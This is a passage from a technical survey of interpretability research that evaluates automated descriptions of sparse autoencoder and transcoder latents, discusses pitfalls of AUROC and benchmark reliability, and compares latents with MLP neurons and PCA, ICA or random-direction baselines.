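When Paulo and colleagues gave latents random descriptions, the median scores were close to these levels, at 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing and −0.02 for simulation.

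### One latent worked through detection

Suppose the explainer describes a latent as "names of musical instruments". The researcher collects 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not, and the scorer gives each passage a high, medium or low probability of activating it. The counts here are invented:

| Scorer's probability | Active passages | Inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 |
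| Medium | 20 | 15 |
| Low | 10 | 80 |

If high and medium both count as "yes", the scorer correctly classifies 90 active and 80 inactive passages, so its accuracy is $170/200 = 0.85$. If only high counts as "yes", it correctly classifies 70 active and 95 inactive passages, and its accuracy falls to 0.825.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random active passage gets a higher probability than a random inactive one, with ties counted as half. Of the $100 \times 100$ possible pairs, the active passage ranks higher in $70 \times 95 + 20 \times 80 = 8{,}250$. The two tie in $70 \times 5 + 20 \times 15 + 10 \times 80 = 1{,}450$. The AUROC is therefore

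$$\frac{8{,}250 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1{,}450}{10{,}000} \approx 0.90 .$$

An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing. If the scorer had answered only yes or no, with high and medium both counted as "yes", the AUROC would have been 0.85, the same as the accuracy on this balanced set.

### Agreement with human raters

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation scores and 0.59 for detection scores. Across 800 latents, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores.

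Correlations of this size are high enough to separate clear latents from obscure ones across a large set, but any single latent's score is a rough guide. Agreement was higher when people and a language model did the same task. In their intruder test, Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.85 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy and a human's.

### How scores mislead

The instrument latent's accuracy of 0.85 came from a test set in which half the passages were active. In ordinary text, perhaps one passage in 1,000 would be. Among a million passages, the scorer would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 active ones and wrongly flag 20% of the other 999,000, or 199,800. Fewer than one in 200 of the flagged passages would activate the latent. Accuracy on a balanced set weights the false-alarm rate as if active and inactive passages were equally common, and AUROC also doesn't account for how rare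 active passages are.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two sanity checks for this kind of error. One randomly deletes half of the labels that mark where a concept is present, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The other adds wrong labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC failed because it barely drops when the description of a rarely active unit is too broad. For example, if a unit is active on one passage in 1,000 and a description fits those passages and as many others, the false-alarm rate is only 0.1%, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9995. F1, which combines the share of active passages found with the share of flagged passages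 that are correct, falls to 0.67.

This weakness inflates scores most for rare units that respond to a particular word. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection and fuzzing tests, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad, but if only one passage in 500 contains the word, a test with 100 random inactive passages will usually include none that do, and the description will get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing some inactive passages that activate latents with similar decoder directions, so that the scorer would have to distinguish the latent from similar ones.

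The same weakness can bias comparisons between kinds of units. A rough description is enough to distinguish a rare unit's passages from random text, but a unit that is active on much of the text needs a precise one. Larger dictionaries tend to have rarer latents. Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for Gemma latents from the 131,000-latent dictionary and 0.73 for latents from a 16,000-latent one. Some of that gap could come from rarity rather than clearer meanings.

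An explainer that reads only the strongest examples can miss a unit's other meanings, just as a human rater can. One Gemma latent is active on "buffer", and more weakly on "buffet", "Buffy" and "buffs". From the strongest examples, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, which scored 0.74 in detection. From examples across the whole range, it also mentioned the other words and scored 0.93. The narrower description would have seemed accurate if the test had used only strong examples. Showing the whole range can also make a description worse. For a latent for food and leftovers, a description based on the strongest examples scored 0.89, while one based on random examples was a vague description of prepositions and articles and scored 0.54.

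Simulation studies often test on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate a unit most strongly, known as top-and-random sampling. This saves money because random text rarely activates a sparse unit, but it also makes high scores easier to get. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues had released. Each file lists the five strongest passages first. A rule that used only this order, predicting more activity in the early passages, scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, averaged 0.160.

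Chen found similar giveaways in material from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and scores of latents. Most stored passages are 17 tokens long and centered on the strongest activation, so predicting activity only on the ninth token, without using a description, gives an average correlation of 0.732. In the fuzzing tests, a software mismatch put an average of 3.6 marks in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. Given the number of marks in inactive passages, a rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the original scoring.

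However, the models do not seem to have exploited the marks. When Chen removed the difference, the one model tested scored the same. Chen also did not show that any published ranking of dictionaries was wrong. The problem is treating the level of a score as evidence about the description. A better control is to repeat the test with descriptions swapped between units. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial scorer averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with swapped ones.

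A weak explainer can also cause a low score. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.70 for descriptions by Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for those by Llama 3.1 70B. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a human each scored 0.75, so the gain from a stronger explainer had leveled off on this test. On simulation, however, the human's descriptions scored higher than Claude's, at 0.36 and 0.30. A weak scorer also lowers the results. Scores from studies that used different models are therefore not directly comparable, and a unit that no model describes well may still have a clear pattern.

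A high score, even on a sound sample, is weak evidence of what a unit does inside the model. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the strings that fit its description, and whether changing its activity changed the model's behavior accordingly. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

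### Functional tests reported alongside

Many studies also test what the latents can be used for, which requires no descriptions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2024) combines several of these tests with a version of detection and has become the standard test suite for SAEs.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognize a known concept, such as French text. The researcher picks the $k$ latents most informative about the concept, trains a logistic regression on them alone and reports its accuracy on new text. High accuracy with $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept closely.

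Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether different concepts depend on different latents. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, for each of several classes, such as four professions. The next step is to set to zero the $N$ latents that matter most for class $i$ and record $D_{ij}$, the resulting drop in the accuracy of the probe for class $j$. The score is

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

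If removing the latents for "nurse" lowered the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, "nurse" would contribute 0.23. A related test, spurious correlation removal (SCR), checks whether zeroing the latents for one attribute, such as gender, can repair a profession classifier that had learned to rely on that attribute.

RAVEL tests causal editing. The researcher copies selected latent activities from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the model continue the text. If the edit succeeds, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the isolation score measures how well the other attributes are preserved, and the overall score is their average.

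### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited these tests in three ways. The first was to run each of them five times on the same Gemma-2-2B dictionary with different random seeds. Any variation had to be noise:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
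| Sparse probing ($k = 5$, 113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TPP ($N = 50$) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between single runs of two SAEs that is significant at the 5% level. It is 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiple is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. With 1,000 latents per run, the auto-interpretability score is fairly stable. However, these figures are for fixed prompts and models. Chen cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues which found that changing such settings affected scores more than changing the type of SAE did.

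Chanin next followed SAEs through training, assuming that a good measure should rise. With $N = 500$, TPP and SCR fell instead. In a harder trial, Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished differences between the variants from noise. Auto-interpretability was not among the seven, four of which measured reconstruction. Lindsey and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 about their sort test and a companion test. Newer SAE designs beat the original one, but the tests could not reliably rank the newer designs against one another.

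The last part of the audit used artificial activations built from known features, so Chanin could compute how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. Sparse probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well. TPP scores at the usual setting of $N = 10$ had a correlation of −0.03 with recovery, and SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. Chanin could not check auto-interpretability or RAVEL this way, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

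A side experiment matters more for the superposition claim. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent kept its encoder but wrote another latent's direction. The auto-interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This is expected because detection depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder alone determines. A high auto-interpretability score is therefore evidence about what the encoder detects, but not about the dictionary's directions, which are the subject of the superposition claim.

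Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights, setting its threshold to give nearly the same L0 as the trained one. It got 0.694. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that SAEBench tests each latent on 4 active and 10 random passages, so a scorer that answered "none" every time would get $10/14 \approx 0.71$. On Paulo and colleagues' balanced sets, an untrained SAE had a median detection score of 0.54. Scores on the two scales cannot be compared without correcting for the different proportions of active passages.

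### Do the scores predict usefulness?

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are better for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to push the output toward a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity, and scored 1,000 latents from each with SAEBench. They then used 100 of those latents to steer the model as it answered ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low.

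The rankings of the 90 SAEs by interpretability and by steering had a Kendall correlation of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had an L0 of about 50. It was slightly negative for L0 values above 500, but there were only 15 SAEs at each level, so those negative values could easily be due to chance.

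Chanin's shuffling experiment makes a weak correlation unsurprising, since steering uses only the decoder direction. Noise in both measures would weaken the correlation further, particularly among SAEs of similar quality.

Most latents steer the model poorly, so Wang and colleagues looked for better ones. They amplified each latent, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the latents with large changes. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer associated with steering scores.

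Paulo and colleagues had seen a hint of the same pattern when they scored latents by how well a description predicts the effect of amplifying them. Latents that scored badly in fuzzing tended to score slightly better on this causal test. For example, amplifying one Gemma latent makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates the latent follows no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6.

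## Comparing latents with MLP neurons

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, a blinded rater scored latents as far more interpretable than neurons. Comparisons in larger models have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers differ in how they adjust neuron activity. Neurons in current models are active, positively or negatively, on almost every token, whereas latents are never negative and usually zero. Without adjustment, latents could score higher simply because they have less activity to explain.

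### Making the comparison fair

A comparison should use neurons and latents from the same part of the model. Marks and colleagues' baseline used coordinates of the residual stream and of block outputs rather than individual MLP neurons. Each coordinate of an MLP block's output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the block, so it mixes their meanings. A neuron's closest counterpart is a transcoder latent for the same block, because both respond to the block's input and add a fixed direction to its output.

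Each gated neuron should also count as two units, one for each sign of its activity. Recall that the activity is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, and write $g_i = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u_i = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g_i$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so

$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g_i + u_i)^2 - (g_i - u_i)^2\right].$$

An input along $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$ therefore produces strong positive activity, and an input along $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$ produces strong negative activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two weight vectors are nearly orthogonal in the models they surveyed. If the vectors also have similar lengths, their sum and difference are nearly orthogonal too, so the text that makes a neuron strongly positive may have nothing in common with the text that makes it strongly negative. Strong activations are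 positive about as often as they are negative.

The last adjustment is to count a neuron as active on a token only when its absolute activation is among the $k$ largest in its layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend a $k$ of about 64. A single activation threshold for the whole model would not work, because in Qwen 3 the activation needed to reach the top $k$ grows about tenfold from early to late layers.

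To illustrate each step, suppose one neuron responds positively to apologies and negatively to dates, and a second responds to soccer. One coordinate of the MLP's output is half the first neuron's activity plus half the second's. On apology, date and soccer tokens, a neuron needs an absolute activity of at least 1 to reach the top $k$.

| Token | Output coordinate | Neuron | Positive half | Positive half, top $k$ only |
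|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sorry" | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| "apologies" | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| "Tuesday" | −2.8 | −5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "goalkeeper" | 3.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The output coordinate seems to be about soccer and apologies, with dates at the other extreme. In the neuron, soccer is no longer a main theme, and splitting by sign removes the dates. The positive half still activates weakly on unrelated words, so a rater who samples the whole range could call it polysemantic. The top-$k$ rule leaves only the apologies.

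That rule also discards much of the layer's output. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found that the ten strongest neurons on each token accounted for 16% of the variance of the MLP's output, compared with 70% for an SAE and 64% for a transcoder. Top-$k$ neurons are therefore a poor baseline for how much of the layer the units explain, though they are a fair one for how easy strong activity is to understand.

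Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that some of the missing variance matters little. They kept only the top-$k$ neurons in each of a model's MLP blocks and trained a linear map to correct each block's output. The model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error was much larger. However, they trained the linear maps partly to match the original model's predictions, so the comparison probably favors the neurons.

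### Two studies with different answers

Much of the case for latents in larger models rests on automated scores that Paulo and colleagues published in 2024. For neurons, they counted only the 32 or 256 most active on each token. The median scores were:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, latents (131,000 per layer) | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
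| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, latents for MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The Gemma latents came from the residual stream, a different place in the model from the neurons. The Llama latents came from the same place as the neurons, and the gap between latents and neurons was even larger in that model. Llama's neurons scored no better than the latents of an untrained SAE. Paulo and colleagues do not report splitting neurons by sign.

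A year later, Ye and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran the SAEBench test suite on five language models, comparing neurons with public SAEs trained on MLP outputs and, where available, with transcoders. They scored the neurons once with all their activity and once with only the top ten on each token. They too did not split by sign, and they counted only positive activity. These are the auto-interpretability scores for a middle layer of two of the models:

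| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| Neurons, all activity | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, top 10 per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

With all their activity included, neurons scored about 0.07 below SAE latents. The top-ten rule cut the gap to 0.01, less than the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary for a reliable difference between two single runs of this test.

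The same rule made neurons worse at sparse probing. The score for Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.827 to 0.768, below the 0.798 for random weights. The weak activity that makes neurons hard to describe apparently also carries information about the text.

One author then rated 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, in random order and without knowing where each came from. For each unit, the rater read the ten texts that activated it most and classified the unit as superficial (for example, responding to a particular word or to punctuation), conceptual or uninterpretable.

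| Units (50 of each) | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, all activity | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, top 10 per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 |

SAE latents had no advantage over MLP neurons. The transcoder had 27 interpretable latents, compared with 18 for top-ten neurons, but a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if there were no real difference. Most of the extra interpretable latents were superficial. Showing only the strongest examples probably made the neurons look more interpretable.

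The rater also guessed which of four sources each unit came from. For neurons with all their activity, 86% of the guesses were correct, because their activity was typically small and highly variable. For the other three kinds, accuracy was between 13% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from chance. The top-$k$ rule therefore also makes blind rating possible.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models cannot explain why they disagree. A smaller $k$ is not a convincing explanation either. Ye and colleagues kept fewer neurons per token, but Paulo and colleagues gained only about 0.01 on Llama by going from 256 neurons to 32.

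The tests also weight errors differently. Half of Paulo and colleagues' test passages activated the unit, compared with 4 out of 14 in SAEBench, so failing to recognize active passages lowers the score less in SAEBench. Even if all of the Llama neurons' 0.26 deficit in detection came from such failures, the deficit on SAEBench would still be about 0.15, far more than the 0.01 that Ye and colleagues found.

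A likelier cause is how strong the tested activations were. Paulo and colleagues drew active passages evenly from all ten deciles, so nine tenths came from below a unit's strongest decile. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that neurons do worse in this range. Neither of the earlier papers varied this factor alone, so differences in prompts and explainer models may also have contributed.

### How many neurons a behavior needs

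Circuits, which are small sets of units that each account for a particular behavior, provide another kind of evidence about neurons. If every neuron contributed slightly to everything the model does, circuits made of neurons would have to be very large.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated each unit's effect on that preference, left the units with the largest effects unchanged and set all the others to their average activity. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it.

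These neuron circuits were as small as the ones built from latents of SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Circuits built from coordinates of the MLP output instead of neurons were about 100 times larger. Earlier circuit studies had often used those coordinates as their neuron baseline, which made neurons look much worse than they are.

Small circuits show that a few neurons account for most of a behavior, but not that each neuron has a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, including groups for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. They treated the signs separately, as in the table above.

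One of the 23 neurons activates negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By changing its strength, the researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. So some neurons are both understandable and influential, but these 23 were selected from 257 and provide little evidence about a typical neuron.

### Latents that copy neurons

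If neurons are often good units, a transcoder may learn to reproduce them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the encoder and decoder directions of latent $j$. For half of a neuron, let $p$ be the input direction that drives it most strongly and $q$ the direction it writes to the output. Latent $j$ is a *neuron feature* if there is some half-neuron for which

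$$\cos(e_j,\, p) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(d_j,\, q) > \tau ,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches do not happen by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 half-neurons per layer and 2,560 dimensions in its residual stream, so the closest half-neuron to a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08.

Both conditions are needed because a latent can write almost the same direction as a neuron and still respond to different text. Among latents whose decoders closely matched a neuron's, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well the neuron's activity predicts when the latent is active. The median AUROC was about 0.61 when the cosine similarity between the two encoders was between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.998 when it was above 0.85.

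Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the activity, because they fire more than ten times as often as other latents on average. The table gives percentages for a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the first and second halves of each model's layers:

| Model | Share of dictionary, first half | Share of dictionary, second half | Share of activity, first half | Share of activity, second half |
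|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (sparser transcoder) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser transcoder) | 2.6 | 7.2 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9 | 17.7 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5 | 9.4 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 31.1 | 24 | 34 |
| Median of all 13 transcoders | 5.5 | 7.9 | 27 | 51 |

In the second half of the layers, neuron features account for more than half of the activity in 7 of the 13 transcoders. Their share rises with depth in 11 of the 13 transcoders. The figures depend on the threshold and the layer. At a threshold of 0.6, neuron features two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B make up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of the activity.

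These results are more consistent with Ye and colleagues' than they first appear. In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, they found that only 3.2% of transcoder latents had a decoder cosine above 0.9 with any neuron, while 66% had none above 0.3. They concluded that a transcoder mostly learns something other than the original neurons, which is true when all latents are weighted equally but much less so when they are weighted by activity.

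Ye and colleagues also found that the copied neurons are easier to understand than the rest. Their rater could interpret 23 of 50 units that appeared in both the MLP and the transcoder, but only 9 of 50 neurons with no similar latent. Transcoders thus seem to copy the clearer neurons more often. When researchers compare neurons with an average over latents weighted by activity in later layers, they are therefore partly comparing neurons with copies of the clearer ones.

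A latent that copies a neuron does not always fire when the neuron does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, even when the neuron was counted as active only if it was in the top 32. The latent can therefore leave out some of the neuron's weaker activity. If the neuron's other meanings occur mostly in the activity that the latent leaves out, it will look more monosemantic than the neuron.

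Shabalin and Piotrowski present two kinds of evidence that latents other than neuron features mostly do not reflect the MLP's computation. One uses the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The Jacobian of the neuron features alone matched the MLP's equally well, while that of the remaining latents had a similarity of only about 0.05.

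The other kind of evidence comes from pairs of transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 latents and a top-$k$ activation function, about 9,800 latents recurred in both runs, of which 7,600 were neuron features. Increasing the dictionary to a million latents raised the number that recurred only to 22,000, and slightly fewer than half of those were neuron features.

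This pattern depends on how the transcoder is trained. With JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, about 67,000 of the 262,000 latents recurred, but only 13,000 of the 262,000 were neuron features. So most of the recurring latents were not copies of neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what they are. Most of the 13 public transcoders also use JumpReLU, so the evidence is too weak to dismiss their latents that are not neuron features as accidents of training.

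Latents can also be checked against a known answer in a simpler case. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that only a fixed number of neurons are active in each MLP block on each token, which makes the block's output a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. A transcoder's latents matched these vectors better than an SAE's, with an average cosine about 53% higher. This result supports using transcoders to look for neuron features, although an ordinary MLP is not sparse by construction.

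### Strong and weak activity

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Lindsey and colleagues' sort test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B to compare the meanings of neurons and latents more directly. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They ran the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten excerpts for each unit and 500 trials for each setting.

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the ten excerpts were those with the strongest activations. With one excerpt from each tenth of the activation range instead, the neurons' scores fell noticeably below the latents'. They fell further with larger $k$, which let in weaker activations.

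The match at the top is only approximate, because 500 trials per setting could miss a real difference of several percentage points. Still, the lower scores across the range are evidence that neurons vary more in meaning than latents.

To examine what the weaker activity contains, Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 neurons from the same layer and grouped the passages that activated each one by which other neurons were active. They used k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, here 16. Another Claude model could tell which of two clusters a new passage came from 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neuron's activity therefore contains distinguishable themes, but these need not be unrelated meanings. For example, a neuron that responds only to apologies could still have separate clusters for apologies in emails and in novels.

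The word "red" provides a clearer example of polysemantic neurons. Given the Russian word for "red" to translate, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to many color words, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of them represents red alone. One of the researchers' own transcoders, however, has latents whose strongest examples contain only "red". The decoder of one of these is close to

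$$0.49\,n_1 + 0.40\,n_2 + 0.21\,n_3 + 0.18\,n_4 ,$$

where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the output directions of the three neurons, in the order above, and $n_4$ belongs to a neuron for words such as "rid" and "rip". This sum has a cosine of 0.78 with the latent's decoder, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone.

Here the transcoder combined several polysemantic neurons into a clearer unit. A public transcoder for the same layer did less well because one of its latents copied the first neuron, including its mixing of "red" and "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski call this example preliminary. It shows that latents can improve on neurons but doesn't establish how often they do.

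Researchers can also combine neurons without training an SAE or transcoder. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) take a matrix $A$ of each neuron's activity on many tokens and factor it as $A \approx ZY$. Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, with all but the largest weights set to zero. The nonnegative matrix $Y$ gives the strength of each group on each token.

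In a test of the groups, a language model described each one and wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Over 75% of the groups responded more to the matching sentences, and the scores were comparable to or better than those of public SAEs for MLP outputs. Each factorization produced only 100 to 400 groups per layer, so the groups cover far fewer concepts than a full dictionary does, but they show that an alternative to single neurons doesn't require a large trained dictionary.

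### Rare phrases in early layers

Tests of concept detection can hide a weakness of neurons. On the 113 classification tasks that Chanin also used, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron beat the best single latent on average in all nine comparisons. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, the neuron did better on 70 tasks, the latent did better on 18, and they tied on 25. Latents consistently did better only on tasks that involved recognizing a particular pair of words.

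The researchers therefore built a larger test from 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, they collected 1,600 passages that contain it, 800 in which the second word follows a different word, and 800 in which the first word precedes a different word. A good detector of "social security" should respond to the pair but not to either word alone. They tested units from the first six layers.

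The neurons seemed to do well, with a mean AUROC of 0.988. In the layer-by-layer results, probes that combined eight neurons reached about this level, while probes that used one neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. Probes that used a single transcoder latent in Gemma 3 4B averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

The researchers then asked whether the single unit chosen for each phrase actually responds most to that phrase. They looked at the passage in a large sample of web text that activated it most strongly:

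| Model and units | Strongest passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder latents | 21.7% |

A neuron can detect a phrase without responding mainly to that phrase. For example, a neuron that responds to government benefits might be most active on "food stamps" but still more active on "social security" than on "airport security" or "social worker". It would separate the test passages well, but a description based on its strongest examples would not mention social security. High probing scores therefore do not establish that neurons represent specific concepts as clearly as latents do.

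The latents' advantage on phrases depends on the transcoder. The Qwen figure of 21.7% comes from a transcoder trained so that smaller parts of its dictionary can also reconstruct the output. An ordinary top-$k$ transcoder for the same model had a similar AUROC, but its chosen latents matched the phrase only 2.6% of the time.

The number of available units probably matters too. The Gemma transcoder has about 262,000 latents per layer, almost 13 times the number of half-neurons, so it has far more room for rare phrases. Gemma 4 26B-A4B offers a partial check. It divides most of each MLP layer into 128 blocks, called experts, and uses eight of them on each token. The experts in each layer have about 90,000 neurons in total, and the chosen neurons matched the phrase 20.1% of the time. The models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that neurons can represent rare phrases more clearly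 when a layer has enough of them.

### Which advantages remain

The evidence differs by layer. In early layers, neuron features are less common, and latents keep a large advantage for rare and specific patterns, at least in the Gemma transcoder. In circuits that Shabalin and Piotrowski traced with nine transcoders, copies of neurons made up at most a third of the latents in the first third of the layers and between 38% and 77% in the last third.

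In middle and later layers, neurons are nearly as interpretable as latents when judged only by their strongest activity. Latents are still more consistent there, because their descriptions are more likely to hold when activity is weak. This finding comes mainly from one layer of Gemma 3 4B and relies on a language model's judgments; Shabalin and Piotrowski collected no human ratings. It agrees with tests by Paulo and colleagues across the activation range, in which neurons scored lower.

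## Comparing latents with PCA, ICA and random directions

Besides neurons, researchers can compare dictionary latents with directions from PCA or ICA, or with random directions. These baselines are available at every point in a model, including the residual stream, and they help separate the possible reasons for the latents' good ratings. Random directions show how meaningful an arbitrary projection looks. PCA shows how meaningful directions look when they are chosen only to capture variance, and ICA shows what a search for heavy-tailed activity can find without an overcomplete dictionary.

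### What each baseline isolates

An arbitrary direction can look meaningful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used the language model BERT to turn sentences into vectors, then collected the ten sentences with the highest activity along each of a set of directions. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each group of ten without knowing whether the sentences had been selected by direction or chosen at random.

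| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as the coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related ones. The pattern also changed with the dataset. Among Quora questions, one coordinate's strongest examples were about the meaning of songs, but among Wikipedia sentences they began with a date. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction is special. In the last row, at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random groups, which is a reason to be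 cautious about studies with a single rater.

Unlike a plain random direction, every SAE latent has a rule that sets weak activity to zero, which can greatly affect interpretability scores. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's encoder directions at random values and kept only the strongest activity, about 30% of the latents still had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7.

PCA ranks directions by variance. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 contributes little variance unless it is very strong, so PCA tends to rank it low even if its meaning is clear.

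ICA looks instead for activity whose distribution is far from a Gaussian, or bell curve. A common measure of this is excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\bar{a})^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\bar{a})^2\big]\big)^2} - 3 ,$$

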